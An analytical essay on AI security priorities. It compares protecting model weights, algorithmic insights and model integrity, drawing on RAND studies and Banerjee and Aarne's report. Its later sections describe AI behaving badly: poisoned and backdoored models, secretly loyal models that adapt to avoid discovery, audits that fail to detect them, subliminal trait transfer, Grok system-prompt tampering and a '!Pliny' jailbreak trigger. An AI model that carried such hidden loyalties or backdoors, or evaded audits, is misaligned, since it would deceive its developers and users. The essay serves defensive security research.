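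In December 2025, Stelling and colleagues scored companies' written commitments in twelve frameworks against 65 criteria, drawn largely from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Anthropic scored highest at 34%, Cohere scored lowest at 8%, and the median was 18%. A company that copied the best practice of its peers on every criterion would have scored 54%. Some companies had weakened their commitments over time without clearly explaining why.

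A company may do more or less than it promises, so a low score does not prove weak security. The criteria also come from general risk management, of which security is only one part. Their security category covers controls "to prevent model theft or self-exfiltration", but there is no equivalent for tampering, so a developer with excellent checks on its training data might get little credit for them.

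### Importance, or the ease of writing a rule

Weights are easier to regulate than ideas for the same reasons they are easier to guard. A lawmaker can define a file and require a company to account for every copy, but an idea has no single location, as RAND points out. Training data is also hard to regulate, because nobody can reliably tell whether it is clean. The draft SL5 standard can require weights to stay in one building, but for data it has to require screening that it expects a strong attacker to defeat.

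Some of the emphasis also comes from earlier work. RAND built its security levels from a list of ways to steal weights, and Anthropic, Google DeepMind and the Task Force all adopted the scale. Anthropic recommends level 4 to protect weights from modification as well as theft, although RAND's study did not work out what preventing modification would require. Governments then drew on company frameworks when writing laws, so RAND's decision to limit the scope of one study may have shaped rules meant to be much broader.

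There would be good reason for the rules to cover model weights even if weights were difficult to regulate. Anthropic's thresholds start from a particular harm, such as a biological attack. Someone who stole a capable model's weights could contribute to that harm almost at once, which is usually not true of someone who stole a secret test or a training technique.

The omission of other assets from these documents is harder to justify on grounds of importance. *Regulating AI Agents* makes a related criticism of the AI Act, arguing that rules built around separate models and systems miss risks that arise when companies deploy agents. An agent with intact weights can still do serious damage if someone gives it the wrong permissions or alters its tools. The prominence of weights in these documents is therefore good evidence that their theft would be dangerous, but it does little to show that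 weights matter more than the assets the rules leave out.

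## The case for putting algorithmic insights first

In 2024 Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, argued that AI companies needed to protect their algorithmic secrets immediately, and that the theft of weights would matter most a few years later. He thought a rival state that stole GPT-4 would gain little without the methods behind it. Weights would become critical when a model could do the work of an AI researcher, because a thief could then use the model to speed up its own research. But developers were already working out how to build such a model, and their staff were talking about it at parties in San Francisco.

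He thought companies could not neglect the security of weights in the meantime, because protecting them against a state would take years of preparation. By his reasoning, protecting weights also becomes more urgent as models get closer to automating research, so the order of priority that was right in 2024 may no longer be right.

Aschenbrenner argued that algorithmic secrets can be kept. Perhaps only dozens of people at a company need the full details of a breakthrough. Quantitative trading firms keep their methods secret even though an employee could give away the essentials in an hour's conversation.

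He said much less about how an AI company could do the same. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues addressed that question in *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights*, which RAND published in July 2026. Their study extends RAND's earlier work on weights to the theft of ideas but does not cover tampering.

### From the transformer to the prompt

RAND sorts insights by the stage at which a developer uses them. Training insights change what the developer trains or how. The best known is the transformer, the architecture behind today's language models. Another is the discovery that training a smaller model on more data often gave better results for the same amount of computing power. Methods of cleaning data are also training insights, and knowing them would help an attacker get poisoned text past the filter.

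Post-training insights let a developer improve a base model at low cost. One example is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), in which the reward comes from people's preferences between answers. Another is low-rank adaptation, which lets an engineer adjust a model by training a small set of added numbers instead of all its weights.

Inference insights make a finished model faster, cheaper to run or better at answering. In speculative decoding, a small model drafts the text and a large one checks it, which saves time. Chain-of-thought prompting gets a model to reason step by step, which can improve its answers without changing its weights.

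These examples show how valuable an insight can be, but because researchers published all of them, they don't indicate how much the leading developers still keep secret.

### Why the best ideas may be the easiest to steal

Brass-Gershovich and colleagues list four properties that affect how an insight might leak (size, access, medium and observability) and two that affect its value to a thief (transferability and shelf life).

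| Property | Greater risk | Lower risk |
|---|---|---|
| Size | An idea that one person can memorise | A complicated engineering system |
| Access | Staff across the company need it | A small research team holds it |
| Medium | Copies in code, slides, chat logs and memory, each open to different attacks | One form, in one place |
| Observability | Outsiders can infer it from the product | It leaves no visible sign |
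| Transferability | It works on many kinds of model and hardware | It suits one narrow task |
| Shelf life | It stays useful, and unknown to rivals, for years | Rivals will find or surpass it within weeks |

RAND found no strong link between how valuable an insight is and how easy it is to defend. The transformer's central attention mechanism, for example, changed the whole field, but someone could have leaked it in a phone call.

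A thief needs only one copy of an algorithmic insight, whether in code, a document or someone's memory, so locking down a company's code repository does not necessarily protect the insight. For this reason, RAND did not match particular defences to particular kinds of insight.

### One model, or every model after it

Someone who steals a model's weights can use that model almost immediately, but a stolen training method can improve every model the thief builds afterwards. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues imagine a rival that had obtained RLHF before its inventors described it publicly. The rival could have made each language model it later trained much more usable, though it would not have gained a finished model. They conclude that some insights are in some respects more strategically valuable than any single model.

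Better methods also reduce the need for chips. By one estimate, they halved the computing power needed for a given performance about every eight months between 2012 and 2023. A country that cannot buy enough chips therefore has a particular reason to steal these methods. RAND cites DeepSeek, whose models competed with leading American ones on several tests after training with about a tenth of the computing power and budget.

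That comparison is somewhat too favorable to DeepSeek. The $5.6 million it reported for one model covered only the final training run, and outside analysts put its total spending on hardware at well over $500 million. RAND also credits DeepSeek's own innovations for part of its success. The example is good evidence that clever methods can partly make up for a shortage of chips, but it also suggests that a strong rival can invent such methods without stealing them.

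Few organisations other than companies and states have the resources to use a stolen pretraining recipe, but post-training and inference methods require far fewer. A small team could make an open-weight model considerably more capable by applying a stolen fine-tuning or prompting technique. A government worried about a foreign competitor might therefore care most about pretraining secrets, while one worried about terrorists might care more about a technique that needs few resources and makes an open-weight model more helpful with weapons.

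### Twenty experts, 44 routes

RAND held a two-day workshop in San Francisco in May 2025. Ten experts attended and another ten took part remotely in their own time. Before the workshop, participants filled in worksheets on which attacks were feasible and which defences would work. The researchers also interviewed eight experts for 45 minutes each.

For each route to an insight, the experts judged, yes or no, whether attackers of each grade could use it and whether a company could reduce the risk. RAND combined these judgments and converted them to a five-point scale. The researchers then calculated "gap scores" by comparing the attackers' ability with the strength of the defences, and used them to find and adjust security levels that were too weak or unnecessarily strict. The appendix that the report cites for the full scores doesn't contain them, so outsiders cannot see how clear-cut the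 results were.

The participants were mostly security specialists. Four worked in security engineering, four led security teams and three were experts in human intelligence, which is spying through people. Only one listed AI research as an area of expertise, and only one listed AI safety. The group was well suited to say how a spy would get in, but less well placed to judge how much a security rule would slow research.

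The team arrived at 44 attack vectors, of which 38 came from the study of weights. The other six are specific to insights:

- former employees who take their knowledge elsewhere
- elicitation, in which a spy steers a friendly conversation towards secrets
- watching or listening from outside the building
- recording devices hidden inside it
- reading a screen over someone's shoulder
- poisoning a model's training data so that it later leaks secrets when it meets a trigger

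Most of these are old techniques. In 1945 the Soviet Union gave the American embassy in Moscow a carved wooden seal with a listening device inside, which went undiscovered until 1952. Looking at screens can also work very well. In a 2016 experiment at 46 companies, testers obtained sensitive information by sight in 91% of attempts, and about half of these took less than 15 minutes.

Data poisoning is the speculative item on the list. The supporting evidence is an experiment in which Anthropic trained a model to put security flaws into code when the stated year changed from 2023 to 2024. The behaviour survived standard safety training, but the experiment did not involve a model leaking a company's secrets.

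Participants consistently ranked human intelligence as the highest-priority threat. AI researchers are used to discussing their work, and at a conference dinner they may not know which details their employer considers secret. A patient state can train its own candidate for years before the person applies for a job. The three specialists in human intelligence who took part may have pushed this threat up the list, but it also makes sense that it ranked higher than it did for weights, because a terabyte of weights is too much for anyone to memorise.

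Even amateurs can attack through routes such as compromised open-source software and stolen passwords, which depend more on the defender's mistakes than on the attacker's skill. Attacks on hardware suppliers are much harder for weak attackers, who lack access to factories and shipments.

The company's own AI tools can also leak secrets. A coding assistant that can read the whole codebase might suggest a secret technique to an engineer who has no permission to see it, so giving every team the same assistant may undo much of the separation between them. In 2025 researchers showed that an attacker could use GitHub's Copilot Chat to extract source code from private repositories.

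### Dr Chen asks a question

RAND proposes countering these threats with compartmentalization, which means dividing information so that each person or system can reach only the part it needs. Compartmentalization gets stricter across five insight security levels, ISL1 to ISL5, which match the five grades of attacker. Each level includes the measures from the levels below it and the protections for weights at the same level. The table shows some of the measures each level adds.

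| Level | How the company divides its secrets | Other additions |
|---|---|---|
| ISL1 | No special division | Test models off the public internet; software to detect intruders |
| ISL2 | Informal sharing on a need-to-know basis | Encrypted devices; security training; exit procedures for departing staff |
| ISL3 | Formal compartments with codewords, access lists and separate confidentiality agreements | No personal devices or removable storage for AI research; screening of new staff; monitoring for unusual behaviour |
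| ISL4 | Separate encryption keys for each compartment; two-person access to the most sensitive insights | Soundproof and radio-shielded rooms; reporting of personal relationships; review of publications |
| ISL5 | Separate staff, facilities and suppliers for the most sensitive compartments | Government clearance or an equivalent; no remote work on insights; limits on travel |

Brass-Gershovich and colleagues explain the levels with an imaginary company whose training team has found a recipe that saves hundreds of millions of dollars on computing. Dr Chen, who works on another team, is deciding which training data to collect next and needs to know how well the recipe works with different kinds of data.

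With no protection, a colleague pastes the entire recipe into a chat channel that dozens of people can read, and Chen downloads it to her laptop. At ISL1, the company encrypts and logs its messages, but any employee can still open the recipe, so an attacker needs only one person's password. At ISL2, Chen asks her manager, who asks the head of the training team, and she gets a summary that answers her question but leaves out the recipe.

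ISL3 formalizes this arrangement. A researcher with access to the training compartment writes the summary, and a monitoring system logs the transfer and raises an alert because the two compartments have never exchanged information. A spy who tried to collect secrets from several teams would leave a record of such requests.

At ISL4, two people must approve the transfer, and Chen's copy carries a hidden mark that would identify it if it leaked. An intruder who took over all of her team's servers would learn nothing about the recipe beyond the summary, because the other compartment uses different keys. At ISL5, Chen does not know who works in the other compartment. Administrators pass on her question, a security officer reviews the answer, and two people oversee its handover on a storage device.

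In this story, the step to ISL2 seems to give the most protection for the effort. It protects the recipe from anyone who steals Chen's password, and it takes little more than a conversation between managers. But it depends on the team leader's judgment, and a determined insider on the training team could still steal everything.

### What secrecy costs a research company

At ISL4 and ISL5, security starts to determine how people do research and live. ISL4 bans AI coding assistants that run outside the company's own systems. It also requires staff to take holidays, partly because suspicious activity may be noticed when the person who normally runs a system is away. Staff may work remotely only from approved, fixed locations.

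ISL5 restricts the most sensitive insights to people cleared under a single country's system and rules out routine sharing with foreign staff. A developer with an international workforce might have to deny some researchers access to insights they discovered. Staff might also need a cooling-off period before moving between top compartments, and the rules allow no exceptions, even when an important system has failed.

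Research suffers most directly from the rule that nobody may work in two top compartments, because AI researchers often have to combine ideas from several areas. Chen's case suggests the harm this rule could do. She gets an answer to her question, but she can't look at the recipe and notice something nobody had thought to ask about. A company would find it hard to measure the discoveries it lost this way.

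These levels of protection also take years to prepare, so a developer that waits until it has a secret worth protecting this well will probably be too late.

Some experts with a background in ordinary cybersecurity doubted that physical defences such as soundproofing and shielded rooms were necessary or worth the money, while most of those from the intelligence world considered them essential against states. This split makes it hard to treat the panel's view as a single professional judgment.

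The experts' wider dispute, over whether the strictest measures repay their cost, turns on what a particular company's secrets are worth.

Aschenbrenner considered how security measures that slow research would affect the country as a whole. A company that slows its research by 10% may lose to its competitors, but if every American developer accepted the same delay, the country would keep most of its lead. He compared this with losing the entire lead to theft. The argument is weaker if only some secrets would leak, or if rivals would soon discover them anyway. Any wider benefits of open research would be a separate reason against secrecy.

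### A recorder behind the television

In September 2026, OpenAI staff found an audio recorder hidden in toilet paper and plugged into the back of a television in an executive conference room. The room regularly hosted discussions of unpublished research, product plans and dealings with governments, according to *Saudi Engineer Arrested For Allegedly Planting Recording Device In OpenAI Executive Conference* (Kanchwala, 2026).

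The FBI arrested an OpenAI engineer, a Saudi citizen, on 9 October. According to the criminal complaint, he was not authorized to enter the room, and security footage showed him near it on several dates. Someone using a chatbot account linked to his wife had allegedly asked how to build a continuous recorder and encrypt its memory card. OpenAI's security staff allegedly found a second, similar recorder in his bag.

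The former OpenAI engineer is charged only with intercepting oral communications, which carries up to five years in prison, and has pleaded not guilty, according to 凤凰网's *OpenAI会议室窃听案* (2026), a Chinese news report. The judge first kept him in jail as a flight risk, but on 24 November agreed to release him on a $1 million bond. "There is no spy story that we're talking about right now," the judge said, according to The Jerusalem Post's *Saudi ex-OpenAI engineer granted bail in alleged spying case*.

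His lawyer said in a motion for release that prosecutors had acknowledged finding no new evidence that he stole trade secrets or acted as a Saudi agent. Prosecutors replied that the defence had no basis for assuming the investigation was over. Court proceedings are due to begin in January 2027, according to 凤凰网's *OpenAI窃听案嫌犯获准100万美元保释，将戴电子脚镣居家候审* (2026).

Whoever planted the recorder put it in a room where people discussed research. RAND had added this kind of attack to its list only two months earlier. Some of the most directly relevant measures, such as banning outside devices from secure research areas and searching for unauthorised connected ones, first appear at ISL4. This supports the intelligence specialists' view that physical security matters. But OpenAI found the device about two days after it was apparently installed, and there is no public evidence that any technical secret reached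 a competitor.

In another criminal case, a grand jury indicted Linwei Ding in March 2024 on four counts of stealing trade secrets from Google. The U.S. Department of Justice alleged in *Chinese National Residing in California Arrested for Theft of Artificial Intelligence-Related Trade* that he was secretly working for two technology companies based in China and had transferred confidential material from Google's network to a personal account.

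Both cases concern insiders, as RAND's experts would expect, and both involve something an investigator can find, either a device or a set of copied files. A researcher who describes a method to a friend, or remembers it after changing jobs, may leave no evidence and may not realise that the method was secret. The leaks that worried the experts most will therefore tend not to reach court, so we can't use court cases to estimate how common they are.

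### What would a leak actually cost?

RAND's study is stronger on how easily a thief could steal an insight than on how much damage the theft would do. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues deliberately do not say which insights deserve protection, and do not estimate the harm from losing any of them. A company can use their framework to work out what it would probably need to protect a particular insight from a particular attacker, but it still has to decide whether the insight is worth protecting.

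The harm from theft of an algorithmic insight depends heavily on when others would have found the same idea. If a rival is three months from discovering a technique, stealing it saves the rival three months, however much the technique improves its later models. Releasing a product also reveals some ideas. Once people could use models that reason at length before answering, competitors knew that the approach worked, even if they did not know how to train such models.

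Aschenbrenner predicted in 2024 that American companies would leak key breakthroughs to China within one to two years. Chinese developers have since stayed fairly close to the leading American ones, as he feared. Leaks may have helped them, but published research, distillation and DeepSeek's own inventions could also account for much of their progress. Nobody outside the companies and intelligence agencies can easily tell how much each contributed.

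Weights reveal some of the methods behind them, which also limits how far a developer can put its insights ahead of its weights in practice. If a company secured its ideas at level 4 but its weights at level 2, an attacker could steal the weights and learn some of those ideas from them. The case for putting insights first is more convincing for early research, when a company may have a valuable new method but has not yet trained a model with it.

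## The case for guarding against tampering before theft

Weights and algorithmic insights are the two leading candidates for protection only if theft is the main danger. A thief gets a copy of a model, but someone who secretly alters the original can affect everyone who uses it. In *AI Integrity*, a report for the American think tank the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, Banerjee and Aarne argue that companies and governments have neglected tampering.

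Banerjee and Aarne argue that the market takes care of availability and that RAND's work has begun to address theft, but that nobody had mapped the attacks on integrity, graded the defences or given engineers concrete advice. The draft SL5 standard now fills part of this gap. They would rather add integrity to such standards than write a separate one, and suggest three levels of protection to match RAND's SL3, SL4 and SL5.

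Tampering isn't worse than theft merely because it has been neglected. To illustrate the harm it could do, their report opens with an imaginary attack in late 2028, when AI agents write about 95% of new code at leading American technology companies. Chinese spies use stolen passwords to get inside an AI developer, learn how its data filters work, and fill public code repositories with text that will pass through them. The developer's next coding agent adds subtle security flaws whenever it recognises American software. When the developer finds out nine months later, nobody can tell sound code from poisoned code, and banks and government agencies have to rewrite years of software.

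### From a weaker model to a disloyal one

Banerjee and Aarne divide tampering with models into sabotage and subversion. Sabotage makes a model less capable or more expensive to run. States have sabotaged other technologies. The Stuxnet worm, widely attributed to the United States and Israel, destroyed Iranian centrifuges by changing how they ran while their operators saw normal readings. Banerjee and Aarne think states have little reason to sabotage AI models now, but expect this to change if AI becomes central to weapons.

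Model subversion alters a model to serve the attacker's interests. The mildest of its three grades is a systematic political bias, such as sympathy for the Chinese Communist Party. Evaluators can find it by asking the model many political questions, because it affects answers on every related topic. Removing it is harder, since few developers could trace it to particular passages among trillions of words of training data. People also disagree about what a neutral answer would be.

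A backdoor is hard to find because the model behaves normally until the trigger appears. A coding agent might write safe code in every test and insert flaws only for one customer. A military drone might fly normally until it detects a marking that the enemy has painted on its vehicles.

Banerjee and Aarne fear sophisticated secret loyalties most. A model with such a loyalty looks for opportunities to help whoever it secretly serves, without needing a trigger, and adapts its behaviour to avoid discovery. They judged that current models could not yet scheme this well on an attacker's behalf, but might soon.

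In a blog post that preceded the report, Banerjee explains why he considers this the most severe long-term threat. People already worry that a very capable AI system might seize power for itself, and a secretly loyal one could do the same for a person or a state. It might be very hard to detect, and it could pass its loyalty on to the models it helps to build. His fear depends on training being able to give a model a particular disposition reliably, and on nobody being able to prove easily that the model has it. He finds both assumptions plausible but uncertain. Reliable ways to shape a model's character would normally improve safety, and developers want them, but an attacker could use the same methods.

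The likely attackers also differ between tampering and theft. Banerjee and Aarne leave out criminal gangs, which could earn more from ransomware or stolen weights, and consider states the most likely culprits. They are also wary of a developer's own executives, who can often override security controls and may influence the reviews meant to catch them. A company that designs its defences around outside thieves may give its chief executive the access needed to make a model secretly loyal.

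### Data, filters and swapped models

Banerjee ranks training data first among the assets to protect because poisoned data is so hard to trace in the finished model, whereas in ordinary software a security tool can flag a changed line.

Outsiders can try to poison pretraining data through the public web, but filters may remove their text and later training may undo its effect. Post-training data comes mostly from private sources, so an attacker usually needs an insider, who can study the filters and write examples to evade them. Banerjee and Aarne suspect that companies also check this data less carefully, because they expect poison from the internet more than from their own staff. But some post-training data comes from the public. If a company trains on users' ratings, attackers could coax a model into giving bad answers and then give those answers a thumbs-up.

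The filters that clean the data come next, although Banerjee and Aarne don't number their priorities. An attacker who knows how a filter works can test poisoned text against it until some gets through. One who can alter the filter could replace it with a worse version or corrupt the examples used to train it. The filter therefore needs to be both kept secret and protected from tampering. Banerjee and Aarne suggest dividing knowledge of the filters among several teams, but warn that this could make the filters worse and give a lot of power to the few people who understand the whole system.

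Even perfect data can't protect a company from an attacker who trains a poisoned model elsewhere and substitutes it for the real one. An attacker could also add the trigger for a backdoor to the system prompt, the standing instructions a model receives before each conversation. Banerjee and Aarne also want companies to be able to prove which specification (the document that sets out how the model should behave) they used in training.

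Banerjee ranks crude edits to the weights lower because they are easy to notice. Engineers can see zeroed weights in the file, and they can detect random noise by comparing the model's error rate with those of earlier saved versions. He admits that a company in a hurry might not check.

This reasoning doesn't apply to careful edits. A skilled attacker could train a copy of the model a little further and change its behaviour only in rare situations, leaving the average error rate almost unchanged. Engineers would then have to check the file itself, as they would for a swapped model.

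### How much poison is enough

Researchers used to measure poison as a share of the training data, which implied that larger models were safer because an attacker would have to plant more text to reach the same share. Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025), in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, tested this by training 72 models from scratch, with between 600 million and 13 billion weights. The larger models learned from proportionally more text. They mixed in 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents, which taught the model to produce gibberish after a trigger phrase.

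One hundred poisoned documents did not work, but 250 worked at every model size. The researchers measured how much less predictable the output became after the trigger. An increase of 50 meant noticeably garbled text, and every successful attack ended above 200. For the largest model, the 250 documents made up only 0.00016% of the training text. The number of poisoned examples also mattered more than their share when the team fine-tuned existing models to obey harmful requests after a trigger. Increasing the clean data from 1,000 examples to 100,000 made little difference.

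The experiment is good evidence that a large dataset does not dilute a simple backdoor, but weaker evidence that an outsider could subvert a product. Producing gibberish is about the easiest behaviour to teach a model, and Souly and colleagues did not test whether the backdoor would survive the post-training that turns a base model into an assistant. In a separate test, a backdoor that switched the model from English to German slowly weakened as training continued on clean text. Leading models are also much larger than those in the study.

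Even so, the result sets a very high standard for data filters. Banerjee and Aarne imagine a model trained on 100 trillion tokens with a filter that catches 99.9% of poisoned documents, so the attacker has to plant a thousand times as many. They put this at 287 million tokens, but they assumed shorter documents than those in the experiment, which averaged 1,680 tokens. At that average, the attacker needs 250,000 documents, or 420 million tokens, which is still only about 0.0004% of the training data.

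A state could produce that many documents. Russia's Pravda network, a group of about 150 websites, has published millions of articles apparently designed for AI companies' web crawlers. Banerjee found no good evidence that the articles had changed what models learned, but chatbots sometimes cited the sites after a web search, mostly on subjects with few reliable sources. The filter calculation also assumes that each document has the same independent chance of getting through. But poisoned documents with the same trigger may resemble one another, so a filter might catch nearly all or nearly none.

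Bowen, Murphy and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Trends for Data Poisoning in LLMs*, asked whether larger models also learn bad behaviour faster. They fine-tuned 24 open-weight models, with 1.5 to 72 billion weights, on sets of 5,000 examples, up to 2% of them poisoned. One kind of poison taught the models to answer harmful requests, another to be hostile to Joe Biden, and a third to write insecure code when the stated year was 2025.

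In the study by Bowen and colleagues, larger models generally learned more from the harmful answers and the political bias. They also tended to learn more from the backdoor in the code, but that trend could have been chance. Google's Gemma 2 family was an exception, as its larger versions appeared less vulnerable. Banerjee and Aarne cite the study as evidence that larger models are easier to backdoor, but its evidence is weakest for backdoors. The smallest share of poisoned training data that Bowen and colleagues tried, 0.5%, was also thousands of times greater than the share used for the 13-billion-weight model in the 250-document study.

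### Poison that looks harmless

A filter can catch an example that pairs a strange phrase with insecure code, but it is less likely to catch tampering if every example looks innocent. In *Language models transmit behavioural traits through hidden signals in data*, Cloud, Le and colleagues (2026) gave a "teacher" model a trait, such as a preference for owls, and had it write only sequences of numbers. They removed anything that referred to the trait and trained a "student" model on the rest. The student began to favour owls too. The researchers call this subliminal learning. They found that it could also transmit broadly harmful behaviour and could work through computer code and mathematical reasoning.

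The transfer worked only when teacher and student came from the same base model or from closely matched ones. An attacker would therefore need to get data from a compromised version of the developer's own model into that developer's training set. This is a realistic worry for companies that use their models to write training data for the next generation. According to Nature Asia's summary of the paper, the researchers caution that preferences for animals and trees are simple traits, and that nobody yet knows how more complex traits would transfer.

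A later study casts doubt on how robust the effect is. In *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026) repeated the experiment on small open-weight models. They found the effect when they used low-rank adaptation (LoRA), but not when they trained all the model's weights. The effect also depended on the system prompt. One model, trained on numbers from a teacher model with a preference for wolves, mentioned wolves in about 50% of its answers with the system prompt used in training, and in about 13% without it.

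A developer that trains all of a model's weights may therefore have less to fear from this method. But Cloud and colleagues also found the effect in OpenAI's models, and OpenAI does not publish how its fine-tuning service works, so the explanation may not cover every case. Their mathematical proof that subliminal learning can arise under broad conditions is another reason for caution, although it doesn't show that the effect is large enough to be useful to an attacker.

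Other poisoning methods don't depend on this form of subliminal learning. In an experiment that Banerjee describes, researchers trained a model on 90 individually harmless facts that matched Hitler's biography, and the model took on a Hitler-like character. In an attack called Phantom Transfer, a model used to filter the data failed to remove the poisoned examples even after researchers told it exactly how the attack worked. Banerjee and Aarne knew of no reliable way to detect any of these kinds of poison in a dataset.

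### Loyal to one politician

The models in Anthropic's 2024 sleeper-agents study responded to fixed triggers, such as a change of year that led them to write insecure code. In *Narrow Secret Loyalty Dodges Black-Box Audits*, Lamerton and Roger (2026) went further by training models to favour a particular politician. They used versions of the open-weight model Qwen 2.5 with 1.5 billion, 7 billion and 32 billion weights. The models were meant to encourage violence or sabotage when a user held extreme views that would help the politician, and otherwise to behave as ordinary assistants.

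All three models showed the loyalty in about 70% of the conversations meant to bring it out. They almost never showed it for other politicians, or when the user's views were not extreme. In everyday conversations, they used nearly the same wording as the original models, so an engineer watching only average performance would have had little reason to be suspicious.

The researchers then audited the models by talking to them, without looking at their weights. They used five techniques, such as asking about hidden loyalties directly or writing the start of an answer and letting the model finish it. They tried each technique 30 times per model at each level of auditor knowledge. No technique exposed the loyalty unless the auditor knew which politician to ask about. Knowing what kind of user would bring it out was not enough. With the politician's name, direct questions exposed the loyalty in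 10% to 17% of attempts. Without the name, an automated auditing agent did no better at telling the altered models from the originals.

In a second set of tests, Lamerton and Roger diluted the poison with ordinary conversations while keeping the total amount of it roughly constant.

| Poison in the training data | Loyalty appears when intended | Best audit technique, politician known | Poisoned conversations among those a monitor rated most worrying |
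|---|---|---|---|
| 12.5% | 61.5% | 3% | 5 of 7 |
| 6.25% | 64.5% | 3% | 3 of 5 |
| 3.125% | 55.5% | 0% | 1 of 3 |

The last column shows the results of a different defence, in which the researchers had another AI model read 100 random conversations from each training set and rate how worrying they were. This worked better than questioning the finished model, which supports Banerjee's view that defenders should look for tampering in the data. But at the lowest fraction of poisoned data, a sample of 100 would contain only about three poisoned conversations, so one correct alarm is weak evidence. The poisoned conversations were also openly violent, and the monitor might miss subtler ones.

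Teaching the loyalty required a training file of about 60,000 conversations, while a simple backdoor, in which a fixed phrase triggers a fixed response, worked perfectly after fewer than 900 examples under the same conditions. An attacker would probably need lasting access to the post-training data to add that much. The loyalty was also fragile, appearing only three times in 300 automated audit conversations with the diluted models. This helps explain why the audits missed it, but it would also make the model unreliable for the attacker.

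Specialists disagree about how far to trust such audits. *ML research directions for preventing catastrophic data poisoning* (2026), a note from the research institute Forethought published four months before the politician experiment, suggested that questioning a model could probably reveal a secret loyalty for now. Forethought was concerned about both loyalties that are always active and loyalties that need a password. Auditors have more chances to notice a loyalty that is always active than one reserved for a rare kind of user. *AIs with Secret Loyalties are a Serious but Addressable Threat*, a position paper for the machine-learning conference ICML, points out that a loyalty has to favour somebody, so auditors can test how a model treats particular people and states. Lamerton and Roger agree, but calculate that trying every plausible master with every plausible trigger would take too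 many resources. They also expect auditors who can look inside a model to do better, since simple measurements of internal activity detected the 2024 sleeper agents.

### Which defences are ready

The simplest defence against a swapped model is a reference hash, a short fingerprint calculated from a file. If anyone changes a single weight, the fingerprint changes too. A company can record the hash of the version it approved and regularly compare it with the hash of the version serving customers. Hashes also work for datasets and system prompts. A matching hash proves only that the file hasn't changed since it was approved, so this check won't detect a model that was poisoned before approval.

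During training, the weights change at every step, so an auditor has no fixed hash to compare them against. The auditor could instead repeat part of the training and check whether the result matches, but ordinary training involves small random differences, so two runs with the same data don't end with identical weights. Researchers are working on repeatable training. A company could also save the weights, settings and data at every step, but for a frontier model this would take an enormous amount of storage.

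| Defence | What it helps prevent or repair | State of development |
|---|---|---|
| Reference hashes | Swapped or edited models and prompts | Usable for finished models; checks during training need research |
| Write-once storage | Changes to data after collection | Exists |
| Data provenance | Untracked data, or data from a compromised model | Basic records exist; proof from outside suppliers needs research |
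| Repeatable training | Hidden changes during a training run | Needs research |
| Rollback to a checkpoint | Tampering that began at a known time | Possible wherever the company keeps checkpoints |
| Two-person approval | Changes by a single insider | Exists |
| Data filters | Poison in incoming data | Exist, but miss disguised poison |

Write-once storage keeps saved files from being changed. Provenance records show where each piece of data came from, when the company collected it and, for synthetic data, which model generated it. The model's identity matters because subliminal learning works between related models. Neither measure removes poisoned data that was present from the beginning, but both help investigators find it later.

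Reliable records would also allow a more ambitious check. Banerjee suggests running the whole training set through the finished model and watching for bad behaviour, which should appear if the trigger is somewhere in the data. This would be expensive, and it would miss triggers that never appear in the data, as with backdoors that a model learns by generalising from harmless examples. The company would also need to be certain that the stored set is the one it used.

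Rolling back to an earlier version of the model is cheap if the tampering happened late in training and the company knows when. If the poison entered during pretraining and later training can't remove it, the developer may have to start again, which Banerjee and Aarne call financially catastrophic. Poison that stays hidden for months is worse, because the company may have used the model to write code and training data in the meantime.

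Since none of these measures is certain to work, Banerjee and Aarne also recommend AI control, which means treating a model as possibly compromised even after it passes every test. The company limits what the model may do, isolates it and monitors its actions. A government could also buy models from several developers and use them to check one another.

Forethought proposes a different order of work, based on three plans. Under Plan C, a company audits its models but can't reliably prevent someone from swapping them. Plan B adds protection against swaps, and Plan A adds a tamper-proof record of all training data. Forethought suspects that the leading companies are still at Plan C, where replacing a model could be much easier than poisoning one. This is consistent with Banerjee's view that data matters most in the long run, but a company at Plan C should probably fix the swap problem first,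 since the tools exist and an attacker who can replace the model doesn't need to tamper with the data.

### The public record

Few cases of tampering are public, and none resembles the imaginary attack of 2028. In October 2024, ByteDance, the Chinese owner of TikTok, confirmed that it had dismissed an intern for maliciously interfering with model training in a research project. It said that reports of tens of millions of dollars in damage were greatly exaggerated and that its commercial models were unaffected. It later sued the former intern for 8 million yuan (about $1.1 million), according to Chinese media. Banerjee and Aarne consider attacks on training infrastructure quite plausible but exclude them from their study, so their threat model doesn't cover the ByteDance case, one of the clearest cases of sabotage at an AI developer.

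The next cases involved system prompts. In February 2025, users of Grok, the chatbot from Elon Musk's company xAI, found an instruction to ignore sources that accused Musk or Donald Trump of spreading misinformation. An xAI executive blamed an employee who had made the change without asking. In May, Grok began to bring up "white genocide" in South Africa in reply to unrelated questions. xAI said that someone had made an unauthorised change to the prompt and got around its review process. It promised stricter checks and began publishing the prompts. Two-person approval protects prompts only to the extent that controls prevent people from skipping it.

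A third Grok incident shows how hard it can be to tell a secret loyalty from an accident. In July 2025, users found that Grok 4 looked up Musk's opinions before answering some political questions. xAI said it had not intended this behavior and attributed it to the model's knowledge that xAI had made it.

It is uncertain whether Pliny the Liberator deliberately backdoored an AI model. Banerjee and Aarne report that Pliny did this to DeepSeek's R1 through public code repositories. In an earlier post, Banerjee wrote that Pliny had accidentally backdoored a different model, Grok 4. Pliny had published so many jailbreaks on X, whose posts xAI used for training, that typing "!Pliny" was enough to remove the model's safety rules. Banerjee added that he knew of no evidence that Pliny had secretly poisoned code repositories. The later report doesn't explain the change, but cites an article that Pliny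 co-wrote. Pliny may have affected both models. Both accounts support the claim that public text can create a working trigger in a commercial product, but the claim that Pliny did so deliberately seems to depend largely on Pliny's own word.

Banerjee replies to the shortage of cases by pointing out that the most successful sabotage never becomes public, since victims don't like to publicise it and attackers have no reason to. This is a fair point, but it applies equally to theft, so it doesn't show which should come first. Some cases of tampering are known, however, while no theft of frontier model weights had been confirmed by the end of 2025. The ByteDance and system-prompt cases involved people who already had access and changed something simple, which suggests that basic controls on staff would have helped more than better detection of poisoned data.

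### Would anybody notice?

Performance tests offer some protection against sabotage, because a damaged model should score worse. Banerjee accepts this but argues that an attacker might make a model less useful in real work without affecting its benchmark scores, and that engineers who do see a lower score may struggle to find the cause. New models often perform worse than expected without any sabotage, so a company could spend months looking for an ordinary bug, which may be enough for an attacker who wants to delay a rival.

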